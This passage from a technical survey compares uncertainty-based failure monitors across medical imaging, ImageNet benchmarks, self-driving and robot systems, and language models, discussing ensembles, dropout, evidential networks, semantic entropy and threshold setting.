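Bernhardt's team added deep ensembles to the comparison but again left out evidential networks. They tested nine methods on six kinds of medical image: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. The test images came from the same sources as the training images, except for the colon tissue images, which came from different clinical centres.

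The team trained all the networks with dropout and switched it on at test time only for the dropout scores. This removed an advantage that dropout sampling had in some earlier studies. Those studies compared it with the MSP of a network trained without dropout, so the benefits of training with dropout counted in favour of the sampling.

No method beat MSP consistently. Three-member ensembles raised accuracy on kidney cells from 66.3% to 68.2% and on abdominal scans from 90.2% to 92.1%, but they did not reliably rank the remaining errors better. The team repeated the test with two more network designs, leaving out the three methods that needed the most extra training, and reached the same conclusion. Because the ensembles had only three members, the result is weaker evidence about larger ones.

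MSP had an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, but on most datasets a monitor using it missed a large share of the errors, even with a threshold that withheld 20% of the correct answers.

### Evidential networks and ensembles on ImageNet

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh compared 19 methods, including evidential networks, posterior networks, deep ensembles and dropout sampling. They attached 18 of the methods to the same pretrained network, trained each on ImageNet, and repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10. When a method offered several scores, such as entropy or variance, they used whichever worked best on the task.

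Most methods had an AUROC for detecting wrong answers within 0.014 of an ordinary network's. The evidential and posterior networks had considerably higher AUROCs, but they were less accurate classifiers, and their advantage disappeared when the team required similar accuracy. It also disappeared when the team measured average accuracy among accepted answers, which equals one minus AURC. Deep ensembles scored highest on that measure, closely followed by dropout methods, and nearly all methods were within 0.03 of each other. The evidential networks' high AUROC is therefore a large-scale example of the effect in the ten-prediction table.

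The same benchmark tested whether scores could separate ordinary images from mildly corrupted ones. A feature distance did best, followed by ensembles and dropout sampling. But the feature distance was the only method trained on corruptions of exactly that strength, and its lead vanished when the team made the corruptions slightly stronger. This test also has the flaw illustrated by the blurred images. The ordinary network still classified more than half of the corrupted images correctly, and a monitor should accept those answers.

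#### Two kinds of uncertainty, one ranking

Mucsányi's team also checked whether methods that split uncertainty into two components produce two different signals. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between mutual information and average member entropy was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12 methods that allow the split, so images that scored high on one tended to score high on the other.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet contains fewer training examples of ambiguous images, so networks learn less about them. The team estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. A monitor that reports "epistemic" and "aleatoric" uncertainty separately may therefore be measuring almost the same thing twice. An ordinary network's entropy and a feature distance were less correlated, at 0.15.

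#### Small photographs are a poor guide

On nine of the benchmark's 13 tasks, the correlation between how methods ranked on the ten-class photographs and how they ranked on ImageNet was below 0.5. This weakens much of the evidence in the field, because researchers often develop and compare scores on the smaller dataset.

As the team corrupted ImageNet images more heavily, accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for detecting errors hardly changed. On the ten-class photographs, the AUROC fell along with accuracy.

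Even when AUROC is stable, a monitor with a fixed threshold can accept a larger share of wrong answers as accuracy falls. Suppose the threshold accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whatever the corruption. About 7% of the accepted answers are wrong when accuracy is 78%, and 43% are wrong when accuracy is 25%. The score ranks answers as well as before, but the monitor accepts more wrong answers because the model produces many more of them.

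### Uncertainty far from the training data

Nobody knows the true class probabilities of real images, so Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, used artificial points on a plane whose chance of belonging to each of two classes depends only on their distance $r$ from the centre. They compared an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble with a loss designed to make its members disagree, an evidential network, dropout sampling and two Bayesian methods that don't use neural networks. They used the standard deviation of the predicted class probability as the score.

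All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where training data were plentiful. As the training set grew from 250 to 10,000 points, average uncertainty rose for the evidential network but fell or stayed level for the other methods. In the experiments by Shen's team, evidence scores stayed level.

Most training points had a distance $r$ below about 30. At distances of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000, the ensembles and dropout sampling gave almost no uncertainty. The evidential network also gave almost none, except at 80 to 120 in one of the two datasets. The standard deviations were roughly proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, which approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Networks built from rectified linear units tend to predict probabilities near 0 or 1 far from the data, and if every member of an ensemble does this for the same class, the members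 no longer disagree.

Whether this certainty is a mistake depends on the data. In one dataset, the ratio of the first class's probability to the second's is $8e^{-r/4}$. At $r = 80$ this is about 0.00000002, so a network that confidently chooses the second class there is right. The networks had no evidence for that answer, but accepting it would not hurt the score of a monitor judged only on errors.

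In a further, more worrying experiment, Grefsrud's team gave both classes identical distributions, so no method could do better than chance. Only a Bayesian mixture model gave high uncertainty far from the data. The team warns against generalising from a few artificial datasets, but the experiment shows that agreement among networks can come from how they extrapolate.

### A chest X-ray test in which confidence pointed the wrong way

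*SpatialUQ* (Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues, October 2026), a chest X-ray study, found almost the reverse of the usual ranking. It tested networks that give a separate probability for each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia or a hernia. It also proposed a new score, which compares the prediction for the whole image with the average prediction for five parts of it. The table shows AUROCs on 25,596 images for DenseNet-121, the study's main network.

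| Score | Passes per image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Five-network ensemble, entropy | 5 | 0.813 |
| Whole image against five parts | 6 | 0.784 |
| Dropout sampling | 30 | 0.664 |
| Five-network ensemble, variance | 5 | 0.658 |
| Confidence | 1 | 0.401 |
| Entropy | 1 | 0.177 |

Dropout sampling did even worse on another network, EfficientNet-B4, with an AUROC of 0.54.

An AUROC of 0.177 is far below the chance level of 0.5, although Mahbub and colleagues describe the results for confidence and entropy as close to chance. A score with that AUROC ranks most pairs backwards, so reversing it would give 0.823, higher than any value in the table. For EfficientNet-B4, reversed entropy would reach 0.879, compared with 0.871 for the study's best combination of scores.

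The training method probably explains the reversal. It gave rare findings very large weights, which pushed their probabilities up. For hernias, the average squared error was 0.943, so the network must have given a probability near 1 to many patients who did not have one. The study also counted an image as a failure if its average squared error was in the highest quarter, whether or not the diagnosis was wrong. Images with many probabilities near 1 have low entropy and large errors, so the test largely measures how badly this training distorted the probabilities.

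The ensemble's AUROC of 0.813 needs caution for a related reason. Its score was the entropy of the averaged prediction, but the entropy of single networks had AUROCs of 0.167 to 0.177 over five training runs. Averaging networks whose entropy ranks outputs backwards would not normally produce 0.813. A reversal of the score's direction between the two calculations would explain the difference.

The ranking changed again when the team applied DenseNet-121 to X-rays from other collections. Dropout sampling scored 0.599 on one collection and 0.764 on another with a more severe shift. On the second, it beat the image-parts score by 0.15. On ImageNet, where the networks' probabilities were sensible, confidence scored at least 0.913 and the image-parts score at most 0.717. Engineers can find a reversed score by checking its AUROC on a few hundred labelled examples before using it.

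### Small datasets

The evidence is weakest where training data are scarce. The breast ultrasound collection in Bernhardt's study had only 780 images, about 546 of them for training. A three-network ensemble barely changed accuracy there (74.2% against 74.0%), although it had helped on the larger collections. The test set, about 156 images, was too small to detect a small difference between scores. Pandey's team showed that evidential networks can also fail to learn the task itself from a few examples per class.

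Uncertainty can also help to correct a prediction when labels are scarce. Gruich, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction*, adjust an evidential network's estimate for a molecule using the measured values of similar molecules in the training set. In the simplest version, each neighbour moves the estimate by a fraction

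$$K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

of the difference between them. Here $P$ is the epistemic variance of the estimate, and $R$ is the aleatoric variance plus an amount that grows as the neighbour becomes less similar.

When a neighbour has an identical structural description, the correction moves the prediction a fraction $1/(1+\nu)$ of the way to the neighbour's value, where $\nu$ is the number of imaginary observations the network outputs. If the network predicts 3 and the neighbour's value is 5, the corrected estimate is 3.18 when $\nu$ is 10 and 4 when $\nu$ is 1. Jürgens and colleagues showed that both values of $\nu$ can fit the training data equally well, so the size of the correction depends partly on which value training happened to produce.

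The best version of the method still reduced the typical prediction error on 14 of 16 datasets, by a median of 19.4%, and by 24.9% on the smallest dataset (340 molecules). Most of the improvement came from choosing better neighbours. On one dataset, adding a learned measure of which neighbours were relevant increased the reduction from 7.9% to 42.4%, with the evidential network unchanged. The results support the correction method more than the accuracy of the variances. Gruich's team also found that dropout sampling was systematically overconfident on these tasks, in line with an earlier benchmark.

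### Which score for which failure

The signals differ more in the computation they require than in their detection rates. MSP, maximum logit and evidence scores need one pass, and a feature distance adds only a calculation with stored training-set averages. Dropout sampling requires a network with dropout layers, and the studies above used 10 to 50 passes. On the whole chest X-ray test set, 30 passes took about 39 minutes and six passes took 8 minutes.

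The table combines these studies with the tests in earlier sections.

| Failure | Best-performing score | Passes per input | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | Deep ensemble, by a small margin over MSP | 3 to 5, against 1 for MSP | Much of the gain comes from higher accuracy |
| Changed appearance | MSP, or its dropout average | 1, or 10 to 50 | Dropout helped small convolutional networks but harmed a ViT; CANARY improves slightly on MSP |
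| New classes | Maximum logit or feature distance when the images look very different; dropout for new classes on wildlife cameras | 1, or 50 for dropout | Evidence scores ranged from excellent to worse than guessing |
| Any failure, with little training data | No consistent winner | 1 for MSP | Few tests, with small test sets; evidential networks may lose accuracy |

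## Early warning of failures in driving systems and robots

A classifier fails as soon as it gives a wrong answer, but a self-driving car usually fails over many outputs. Its network produces a new steering angle several times a second, and one poor angle does no harm if the next few correct it. Serious failures, such as leaving the road, come after the first poor outputs. An alarm is useful only if it leaves time to slow down or hand control to a person, and a false alarm causes an unnecessary stop or handover.

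A steering network also outputs a number, the steering angle, rather than a choice among classes, so it has no softmax from which to compute MSP or entropy. The variance of its output across an ensemble or across dropout runs can still be computed.

### Thresholds fitted on normal operation

Engineers usually have to set the threshold before they have seen the failures it should catch. Weiss and Tonella recommend deciding what rate of false alarms is acceptable and setting the threshold so that normal data exceed it at that rate. They argue against choosing it by weighing false alarms against missed failures, even if a few failures are on record, because those few may not resemble the ones that occur in use.

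Weiss and Tonella tested this rule on four image classifiers. With a threshold that allowed 10% false alarms on ordinary handwritten digits, most monitors accepted about 88% of new ordinary digits but only about half of corrupted ones. For nine of the 11 scores, accuracy was at least 95% on the accepted corrupted digits, compared with about 74% on all corrupted digits. However, the rule does not limit missed failures.

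In a system that runs continuously, even a low false alarm rate can produce frequent false alarms. If a monitor checks its score once a second, a false alarm rate of 5% means one false alarm every 20 seconds on average, 1% means one every 100 seconds, and 0.1% means one about every 17 minutes.

### A monitor for a lane-keeping car

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, applied this kind of threshold to DAVE-2, an Nvidia network that turns a camera image into a steering angle. They trained it in the Udacity driving simulator on more than 32,000 images of human driving in sunny weather. Their monitor works as follows:

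1. For each camera image, compute the variance of the steering angles from an ensemble or from repeated dropout runs.
2. Divide the drive into short windows and keep the highest score in each.
3. Fit a Gamma distribution, a curve for positive numbers with a long upper tail, to the window scores from normal driving.
4. Set the threshold at a high point on that curve, such as the value that only one normal window in 1,000 should exceed.

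Fitting a curve to the recorded scores makes it possible to set a threshold beyond all of them, but the estimated false alarm rate is then only as accurate as the curve's tail.

The test set contained 265 failures in which the car left the track. Some came from 21 laps in extreme conditions, such as snow at night, and some from 30 laps in milder rain, fog or snow. The rest came from laps in sunny weather, driven by models that researchers had deliberately given faults, such as inadequate training data. For each failure, the team checked whether the monitor had raised an alarm one, two or three seconds earlier. Previous research in the simulator had found that three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at the car's speed of 30 miles per hour. The car travels about 40 metres in that time.

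#### Weighing missed failures against false alarms

The team judged each monitor by its F3 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of failures that the monitor catches:

$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P + R}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{1}{F_3} = \frac{0.1}{P} + \frac{0.9}{R}$$

The F3 score gives recall nine times the weight of precision. A monitor that catches every failure but is wrong in half its alarms scores 0.91, while one that raises no false alarms but misses half the failures scores 0.53. The more common F1 score would be 0.67 for both. Because F3 penalises false alarms only lightly, a monitor that raised an alarm in every window would score 0.71 if a fifth of the windows in a test preceded failures.

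#### Results by ensemble size and warning time

The table includes two competing monitors. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs an image, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an unfamiliar scene. ThirdEye uses attention maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most influence the driving network. Precision and recall are averages over the three kinds of failure and the three warning times.

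| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3, 1 s before | F3, 2 s before | F3, 3 s before | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.85 | under 5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 13.6 ms |
| Dropout, 128 runs | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 46.9 ms |
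| SelfOracle | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | about 105 times an ensemble's |

Larger ensembles mainly reduced false alarms. In extreme weather, ensembles of five, ten and 50 networks all detected every failure at every warning time, but precision was 0.42 with five or ten networks and 1.00 with 50. Failures in milder weather were harder to detect early. Three seconds before them, the ensemble of ten detected 79% and the other two each detected 70%.

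The team tested dropout at rates from 0.05 to 0.35 and with 2 to 128 runs. The lowest rate worked best, and using more than 32 runs did not help. Dropout did much better on damaged models (F3 of about 0.90) than in unfamiliar weather (0.65 to 0.71).

SelfOracle showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.92 in extreme weather and 0.57 on damaged models. It uses only the camera image, so it can detect a faulty driving network only if the car's position makes the view unusual. Grewal and colleagues conclude that ensembles beat both rivals under all conditions, but in extreme weather SelfOracle scored higher than the ensembles of five and ten, which both scored 0.87.

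The results may also be better than an engineer could expect in practice. The team tried five thresholds and reported each monitor's results at its best one, which they could identify only because they knew where the failures were. Reporting only the best threshold probably helped the ensembles less than it helped dropout, because the ensembles did well at all five thresholds while dropout did worse at the stricter ones.

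### A second study in the same simulator

In *MARMOT*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles gave much weaker warnings. Their monitor, MarMot, checks whether the driving network reacts sensibly when the image changes. If the image is mirrored, for example, the network should steer by the same amount in the opposite direction. If it outputs 0.20 for the original image and −0.05 for the mirrored one, the score is 0.15, the difference between −0.05 and the expected −0.20. Four other checks darken the image, change its contrast, add noise or blur it, and in each case the steering angle should stay the same. Each check needs only one extra pass through the network.

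The team tested the monitors on recordings from the Udacity simulator and on a small physical rover that followed coloured tape around two indoor circuits. The table shows the share of failures each monitor caught. Cells with two figures give one for each circuit.

| Monitor | Simulator, weather | Simulator, damaged models | Rover, altered images | Rover, changed surroundings | Rover, damaged models |
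|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirror check | 54% | 43% | 35%, 65% | 44%, 56% | 100%, 100% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 26% | 22% | 31%, 37% | 11%, 11% | 53%, 33% |
| Dropout, 16 runs | 17% | 46% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 50%, 33% |
| SelfOracle | 100% | 79% | 9%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 0%, 0% |

The simulated weather recordings included the same 30 laps of rain, fog and snow on which Grewal's ensemble of ten had an average recall of 92%. Part of the gap probably comes from the threshold. Ayerdi and colleagues found that some monitors' scores did not fit any standard distribution, so they set each threshold 10% above the highest score from normal driving. A single unusual frame can then make a monitor much less sensitive. The ensemble in the simulated tests raised no false alarms but missed most failures.

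The threshold cannot be the whole explanation, because the ensemble's AUROC does not depend on it and was only 0.73 for weather and 0.42 for damaged models. The 0.42 may reflect how the teams built their ensembles. For each damaged model, Ayerdi's team trained ten networks with the same kind of damage, so the members were likely to share its errors. Grewal's team kept only networks that could drive several laps without a mistake, and appears to have run them on recordings of the damaged models' drives. Healthy networks may disagree about the unusual views from a badly steered car. In a real car, faulty training data would normally affect every member, so the lower result may be more realistic for that kind of defect.

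#### Where the studies agree

All three studies give reasons to doubt dropout sampling. In Weiss and Tonella's comparison of classifiers, MSP from a single pass had a better average rank than any dropout score. Grewal's best dropout monitor was about as good as SelfOracle but took slightly longer. Ayerdi's dropout monitor caught none of the rover failures caused by altered images or surroundings.

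The evidence for ensembles is more mixed. Weiss and Tonella rank ensembles best overall, but this depends on how the monitor summarises the members' answers. Among the 11 scores, the ensemble's variation ratio had the best average rank (3.9), MSP was second (5.1) and the ensemble's mutual information was last (7.8). No score was best on every dataset, and about 20 ensemble members or dropout runs were enough for most scores.

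#### False alarms and time to react

Ayerdi's team also recorded the rover in unusual conditions that it handled successfully. On the first circuit, the mirror check raised no false alarms on normal laps, but it raised them on 50% of laps with mildly altered images and 53% of laps with mildly damaged models. The ensemble's rates for these two groups were 0% and 43%. False alarm rates from normal driving can therefore understate how often a monitor will interrupt a system that is working well.

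How early the monitors could warn of a failure depended on its cause. Altered images typically pushed the rover off the track within five to seven seconds, and every monitor did much worse when it had to raise the alarm one or two seconds before the rover left the track. Damaged models drove for 20 to 40 seconds before failing. The mirror check predicted these failures almost as well when it had to warn four seconds ahead, but the ensemble became steadily less reliable the earlier it had to warn.

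The rover's own computer also limited which methods could run. The rover's camera took ten images a second, so the computer had 100 milliseconds to process each one. The ensemble took slightly longer than that, and 16 dropout runs took 175 milliseconds. Grewal's much shorter times were measured on a desktop computer.

### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model is a large network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Training an ensemble of small driving networks takes few computing resources, since each of Grewal's took up only about 4.7 megabytes, but training several vision-language-action models takes far more. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that need only one model.

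#### Token confidence

Some models, such as OpenVLA, produce each movement as a series of tokens, much as a language model produces words, so every token has a probability. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes two ways to combine the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ of a movement's tokens:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k, \qquad s_{\text{max}} = \max_k\,(-\log p_k)$$

If six of seven tokens have a probability of 0.9 and the other has 0.2, the mean negative log-probability is 0.32 and the maximum is 1.61. The maximum makes a single doubtful part of the movement easier to notice.

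Neither version is a reliable warning. *SAFE* (2025) compares both with other scores on simulated household tasks. The table shows AUROCs for detecting failed attempts at tasks the detectors had not seen.

| Score | Sampled actions per step | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, maximum | 1 | 0.538 | 0.694 |
| Token entropy, maximum | 1 | 0.531 | 0.630 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 10 | 0.654 | 0.745 |
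| Distance between internal features | 1 | 0.695 | 0.846 |
| Small network trained to predict failure | 1 | 0.735 | 0.804 |

The last two scores have an advantage because they use labelled failures as well as successes. They also add little delay. The trained detector takes less than a millisecond, whereas drawing ten actions more than doubles π0-FAST's running time. The alarm threshold still comes only from successful attempts, and it varies over the course of a task, so a score that is normal near the end can raise an alarm near the beginning.

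#### Disagreement between two policies

Other models, such as SmolVLA, start from random numbers and refine them into a continuous movement, so they have no action tokens to score. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, measured the disagreement between two separately trained copies of SmolVLA and compared it with a score that needs only one copy. The single-copy score measures how well the training demonstrations cover a new situation:

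$$u(z) = 1 - k(z, Z)\,(K_{ZZ} + \lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z, z)$$

$z$ is the model's internal features in the new situation, $Z$ is its features in the demonstrations, and $k$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. The matrix $K_{ZZ}$ contains the similarities between demonstrations, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With one demonstration and a negligible $\lambda$, the score is $1 - k^2$, which is 0 for an identical situation and 0.75 for a similarity of 0.5.

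Across ten simulated tasks, both approaches gave higher uncertainty to tasks on which the robot did badly. The rank correlation was 0.75 for the two-copy ensemble and 0.77 for the better single-copy score, compared with 0.43 for the entropy of sampled actions. Counting each task's training demonstrations did better than all three, at 0.82. In half of the test, seven of the ten tasks had no demonstrations, so a score could do well just by separating new tasks from familiar ones.

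Predicting which attempts at the *same* task would fail was much harder. The ensemble had an AUROC of 0.55, and the best single-copy score had 0.61. Some of the difficulty was due to chance, because 44% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between repeated attempts from the same starting position, which a score computed before the robot moves cannot predict.

The scores predicted failures better when Keller and colleagues changed the inputs, for example by rewording the instruction or blacking out the camera on the robot's wrist. AUROC rose to 0.75 for the ensemble and 0.79 for the best single-copy score. But mild image noise raised the wrist camera's uncertainty score without making the robot fail more often. An alarm helps only if the fallback does better than the robot would have. When something partly hid the target object, handing the task to a stronger model lowered the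 success rate by 9 percentage points.

The single-copy score was far cheaper. It took 0.8 minutes of graphics-processor time to score 500 starting positions, against 38.8 minutes for the ensemble.

#### Random changes to one model

In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) made four copies of a model called π0.5 by adding small random changes to some of its weights. They then measured how much the copies' movements differed from each other and from the original's. Like dropout runs, the copies all come from one trained network, so no more models have to be trained.

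To set the threshold, the researchers recorded the peak score in each of 50 successful attempts and took the second-highest peak. Under the same conditions, this limits false alarms to about 5% of new successful attempts. They then tested the monitor on 6,000 simulated attempts with moved objects, new surroundings or objects that looked different.

The altered copies had the best average AUROC, at 0.866, followed by the entropy of sampled actions (0.843) and their variance (0.814). A novelty detector, which measured how unfamiliar the model's internal features were, had 0.736. AUROC varied widely across the 12 test sets, from 0.640 to 0.961 for the altered copies. When the monitor detected a failure, its alarm came on average 56% of the way through the attempt. A robot that confidently pursues the wrong goal may not trigger the alarm, a problem covered in a later section.

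### Whether simulator results carry over to physical robots

SelfOracle caught every weather failure in Ayerdi's simulator tests but at most 10% of any kind of failure on the rover. This may be due more to the choice of tracks than to the difference between simulation and reality. The normal laps in the simulator came from the track used for training, whereas the rover drove on new circuits. An autoencoder may reconstruct even normal images of a new circuit poorly, which would raise the alarm threshold and hide later problems.

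The detection methods in *SAFE* carried over better to a physical robot arm. With 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at each of 13 tasks, a detector trained on labelled failures again did best, and one based on feature distance came close. The detectors were trained on new recordings from the arm, so the test supports the choice of method but doesn't show that a detector trained in a simulator would work on a real robot.

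Lee and Har also tested their monitor on a physical arm that put a cup in a box. They trained the robot with a green cup and tested it with a black one, in 30 successful and 20 failed attempts. The novelty detector, which had trailed by a wide margin in the simulator, had the best AUROC here at 0.948, compared with 0.862 for the altered copies and 0.716 for the entropy of sampled actions. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity may be a better sign of failure when a robot has only one task.

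The random weight changes also had to be smaller on the physical arm. The best setting in the simulator was 0.6, but on the arm even 0.3 gave an AUROC of only 0.40, and Lee and Har used 0.1. They needed ten recorded failures to find that value, so the monitor still depended on failure data, which engineers often lack before a robot is in use.

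## Uncertainty signals for language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Each step is therefore a classification, so a monitor can compute MSP or entropy at each step. But a monitor usually has to assess a whole answer, and a token's probability is a poor guide to the answer's reliability.

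A correct answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one wording can understate a model's confidence in the answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It is Paris" 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" 0.1. The answer Paris has a total probability of 0.9, but no single wording has more than 0.5. A token's probability also reflects how text of that kind usually continues, so it depends on style, word choice and common misconceptions as well as on facts.

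Large language models are also so expensive to train that few developers can afford several. Researchers have proposed cheaper substitutes, but they use "ensemble" to mean different things. The word can refer to several answers sampled from one set of weights, to several models with different weights, or, in some papers, to a combined scorer that merges several uncertainty scores for the same answer into one.

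### Token probabilities

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of only 0.08. Two common scores avoid this problem: the geometric mean of the token probabilities and the lowest token probability. For ranking, they are equivalent to the mean and maximum negative log-probabilities, which are also used to rank a robot's movements.

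Which one works better depends on the task. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, tested both on answers from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The minimum was excellent on short factual questions but ranked near the bottom on grade-school mathematics problems. This may be because many words in a worked solution could be different without changing the result, so a single improbable token was less informative.

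Training can also distort the probabilities. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to each answer letter in multiple-choice questions. It tested base models, which have only learned to predict text, and versions tuned to follow instructions. The tuned models usually put nearly all the probability on one letter, though some Mistral models were exceptions. When right and wrong answers both get probabilities near 100%, a monitor can't easily use those probabilities to tell them apart.

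Models trained to reason before answering varied by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral had the same problem, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread their probabilities more and were better calibrated. Müller and colleagues suspect the developers' training methods, which are not public, explain the difference.

Expected calibration error may not reveal the distortion, because it can be low even when the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Müller et al. therefore recommend also looking at the full calibration plot.

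### Stated confidence

A simple alternative is to prompt the model for a confidence estimate. In one version, the model writes a probability after its answer. In another, called P(True), the model is prompted again to label the answer true or false, and the score is the probability of the token for "true".

Müller and colleagues tested both on reasoning questions, from grade-school mathematics to graduate-level science. They collected 685,000 long responses from up to 20 open-weight models. The final answers were numbers or multiple-choice options, so they could check them automatically.

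Neither the written probabilities nor P(True) was reliable. The written probabilities took only a few values, mostly high, and in the instruction-tuned models they had no meaningful relation to accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better, especially gpt-oss on the hardest questions. P(True) was close to 1 for most answers in several models and did not track correctness either. The team suggests that once a model has followed one line of reasoning, it tends to rate the resulting answer as correct.

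Bouchard and Chauhan got similar results from older models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which judged answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain. On one set of arithmetic problems answered by Gemini, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.88 for a score based on repeated answers. Newer models may be better judges, so these figures don't establish a limit on the method.

### Agreement among repeated answers

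Answer frequency, the share of repeated responses that give the same answer, was the best-calibrated score in Müller's benchmark. The team drew ten responses to each prompt, so an answer that appears in seven of them scores 0.7.

Repeated sampling resembles an ensemble, but the responses differ only in the random choice of tokens. With enough samples, the frequency of an answer approaches its total probability over all its wordings and all the lines of reasoning that lead to it. Answer frequency is in effect an MSP computed over meanings instead of tokens. It can be informative even when the probability of the final answer letter is not, because the reasoning before that letter may already have determined it. The letter can then have a high probability within each response even if separate responses reach different letters.

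For free text, a program first has to decide which responses mean the same thing. Semantic entropy does this with a second, smaller model that checks whether one text implies another. Responses that imply each other go into the same group $C$, and the score is the entropy of the group shares:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_C P(C) \log P(C)$$

If ten responses fall into groups of seven, two and one, the semantic entropy is 0.80. If every wording counted as a different answer, ten differently worded responses would have the maximum entropy of 2.30 even if they all meant the same thing.

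Bouchard and Chauhan drew 15 extra responses per question. On one set of factual questions, only 28% of Gemini's answers were correct. Keeping only the answers whose best repeated-answer score was at least 0.6 raised accuracy to 63%, which still left more than a third of the accepted answers wrong.

A model's answers can also disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, a model asked to name an American president may give a different correct name each time. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, using questions that were hard for different reasons. The scores consistently did worse when the uncertainty came from ambiguous questions or from several valid answers than when it came only from gaps in the model's knowledge.

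#### The objection that consistency is not correctness

In a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, Tiejin Chen, Longchao Da and colleagues (2026) argue that most popular scores measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. Semantic entropy sorts responses into groups, and related methods estimate the number of groups from a graph of similarities. Neither step uses outside facts. The team's slides give the example of a model that wrongly answers "Sydney" three times when asked for the capital of Australia.

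The team also found that different scores flag different questions. They took the 10% of science questions that each score rated most uncertain for the model Qwen2.5-32B. The reported overlap implies that semantic entropy and P(True) shared only about 15 of every 100 flagged questions, while unrelated scores would share 10. Disagreement between responses also depends on the sampling temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, a model gives the same response every time, whether or not it is right.

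One objection is that consistency predicts correctness well enough in practice. The team reply that easy cases dominate the average results, while the most dangerous errors are the ones a model repeats confidently. They propose measuring how many errors a score catches when the false alarm rate is fixed at a very low level, such as 0.1%. Another objection is that uncertainty should describe a model's belief, so high confidence in a false belief is an accurate report. They answer that a safeguard needs to detect errors, and that researchers already judge the scores by correctness when they compute AUROC.

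The argument shows that agreement can't guarantee truth, but agreement may still be informative, and Müller's results are evidence that it is for checkable science questions. The claim also fits P(True) less well than the other scores. The team's evidence for P(True) is that answers with high and low scores form separate clusters in the model's internal features. This shows that the features reflect the score, but the score could still depend on whether the answer is correct. The team exempts token entropy, classifiers trained on correctness labels, and ensembles of separately trained models, which measure disagreement between models, from the claim.

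### Logits as evidence

Evidence scores might distinguish a model with several good answers from one with none. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA-2 to name a president. The most probable first name had a probability of only 0.377, although several would have been correct. A question about the future of the universe produced a much higher probability, which the team attribute to the model having learned only one hypothesis.

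Their method, LogTokU, takes the $K$ largest logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ at a step and computes two of the Dirichlet scores described earlier. The aleatoric score is the expected entropy, with the logits as the Dirichlet parameters. The epistemic score is the vacuity, with the logits as the evidence:

$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_k (z_k + 1)}$$

Prior networks, in contrast, use the exponentials of the logits as parameters.

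| Two largest logits | Softmax of the two | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 18 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.050 |
| 30, 28 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.033 |

High aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty is meant to indicate that several tokens are suitable, while high scores on both are meant to indicate that the model lacks knowledge. In a medical answer from LLaMA-2, both scores were high where the model recommended chromium to diabetes patients, and both were low in the fixed phrase "has been". Only the aleatoric score was high at a comma that many other words could have replaced. Ma and colleagues also used the scores to guide two applications and report that this was effective.

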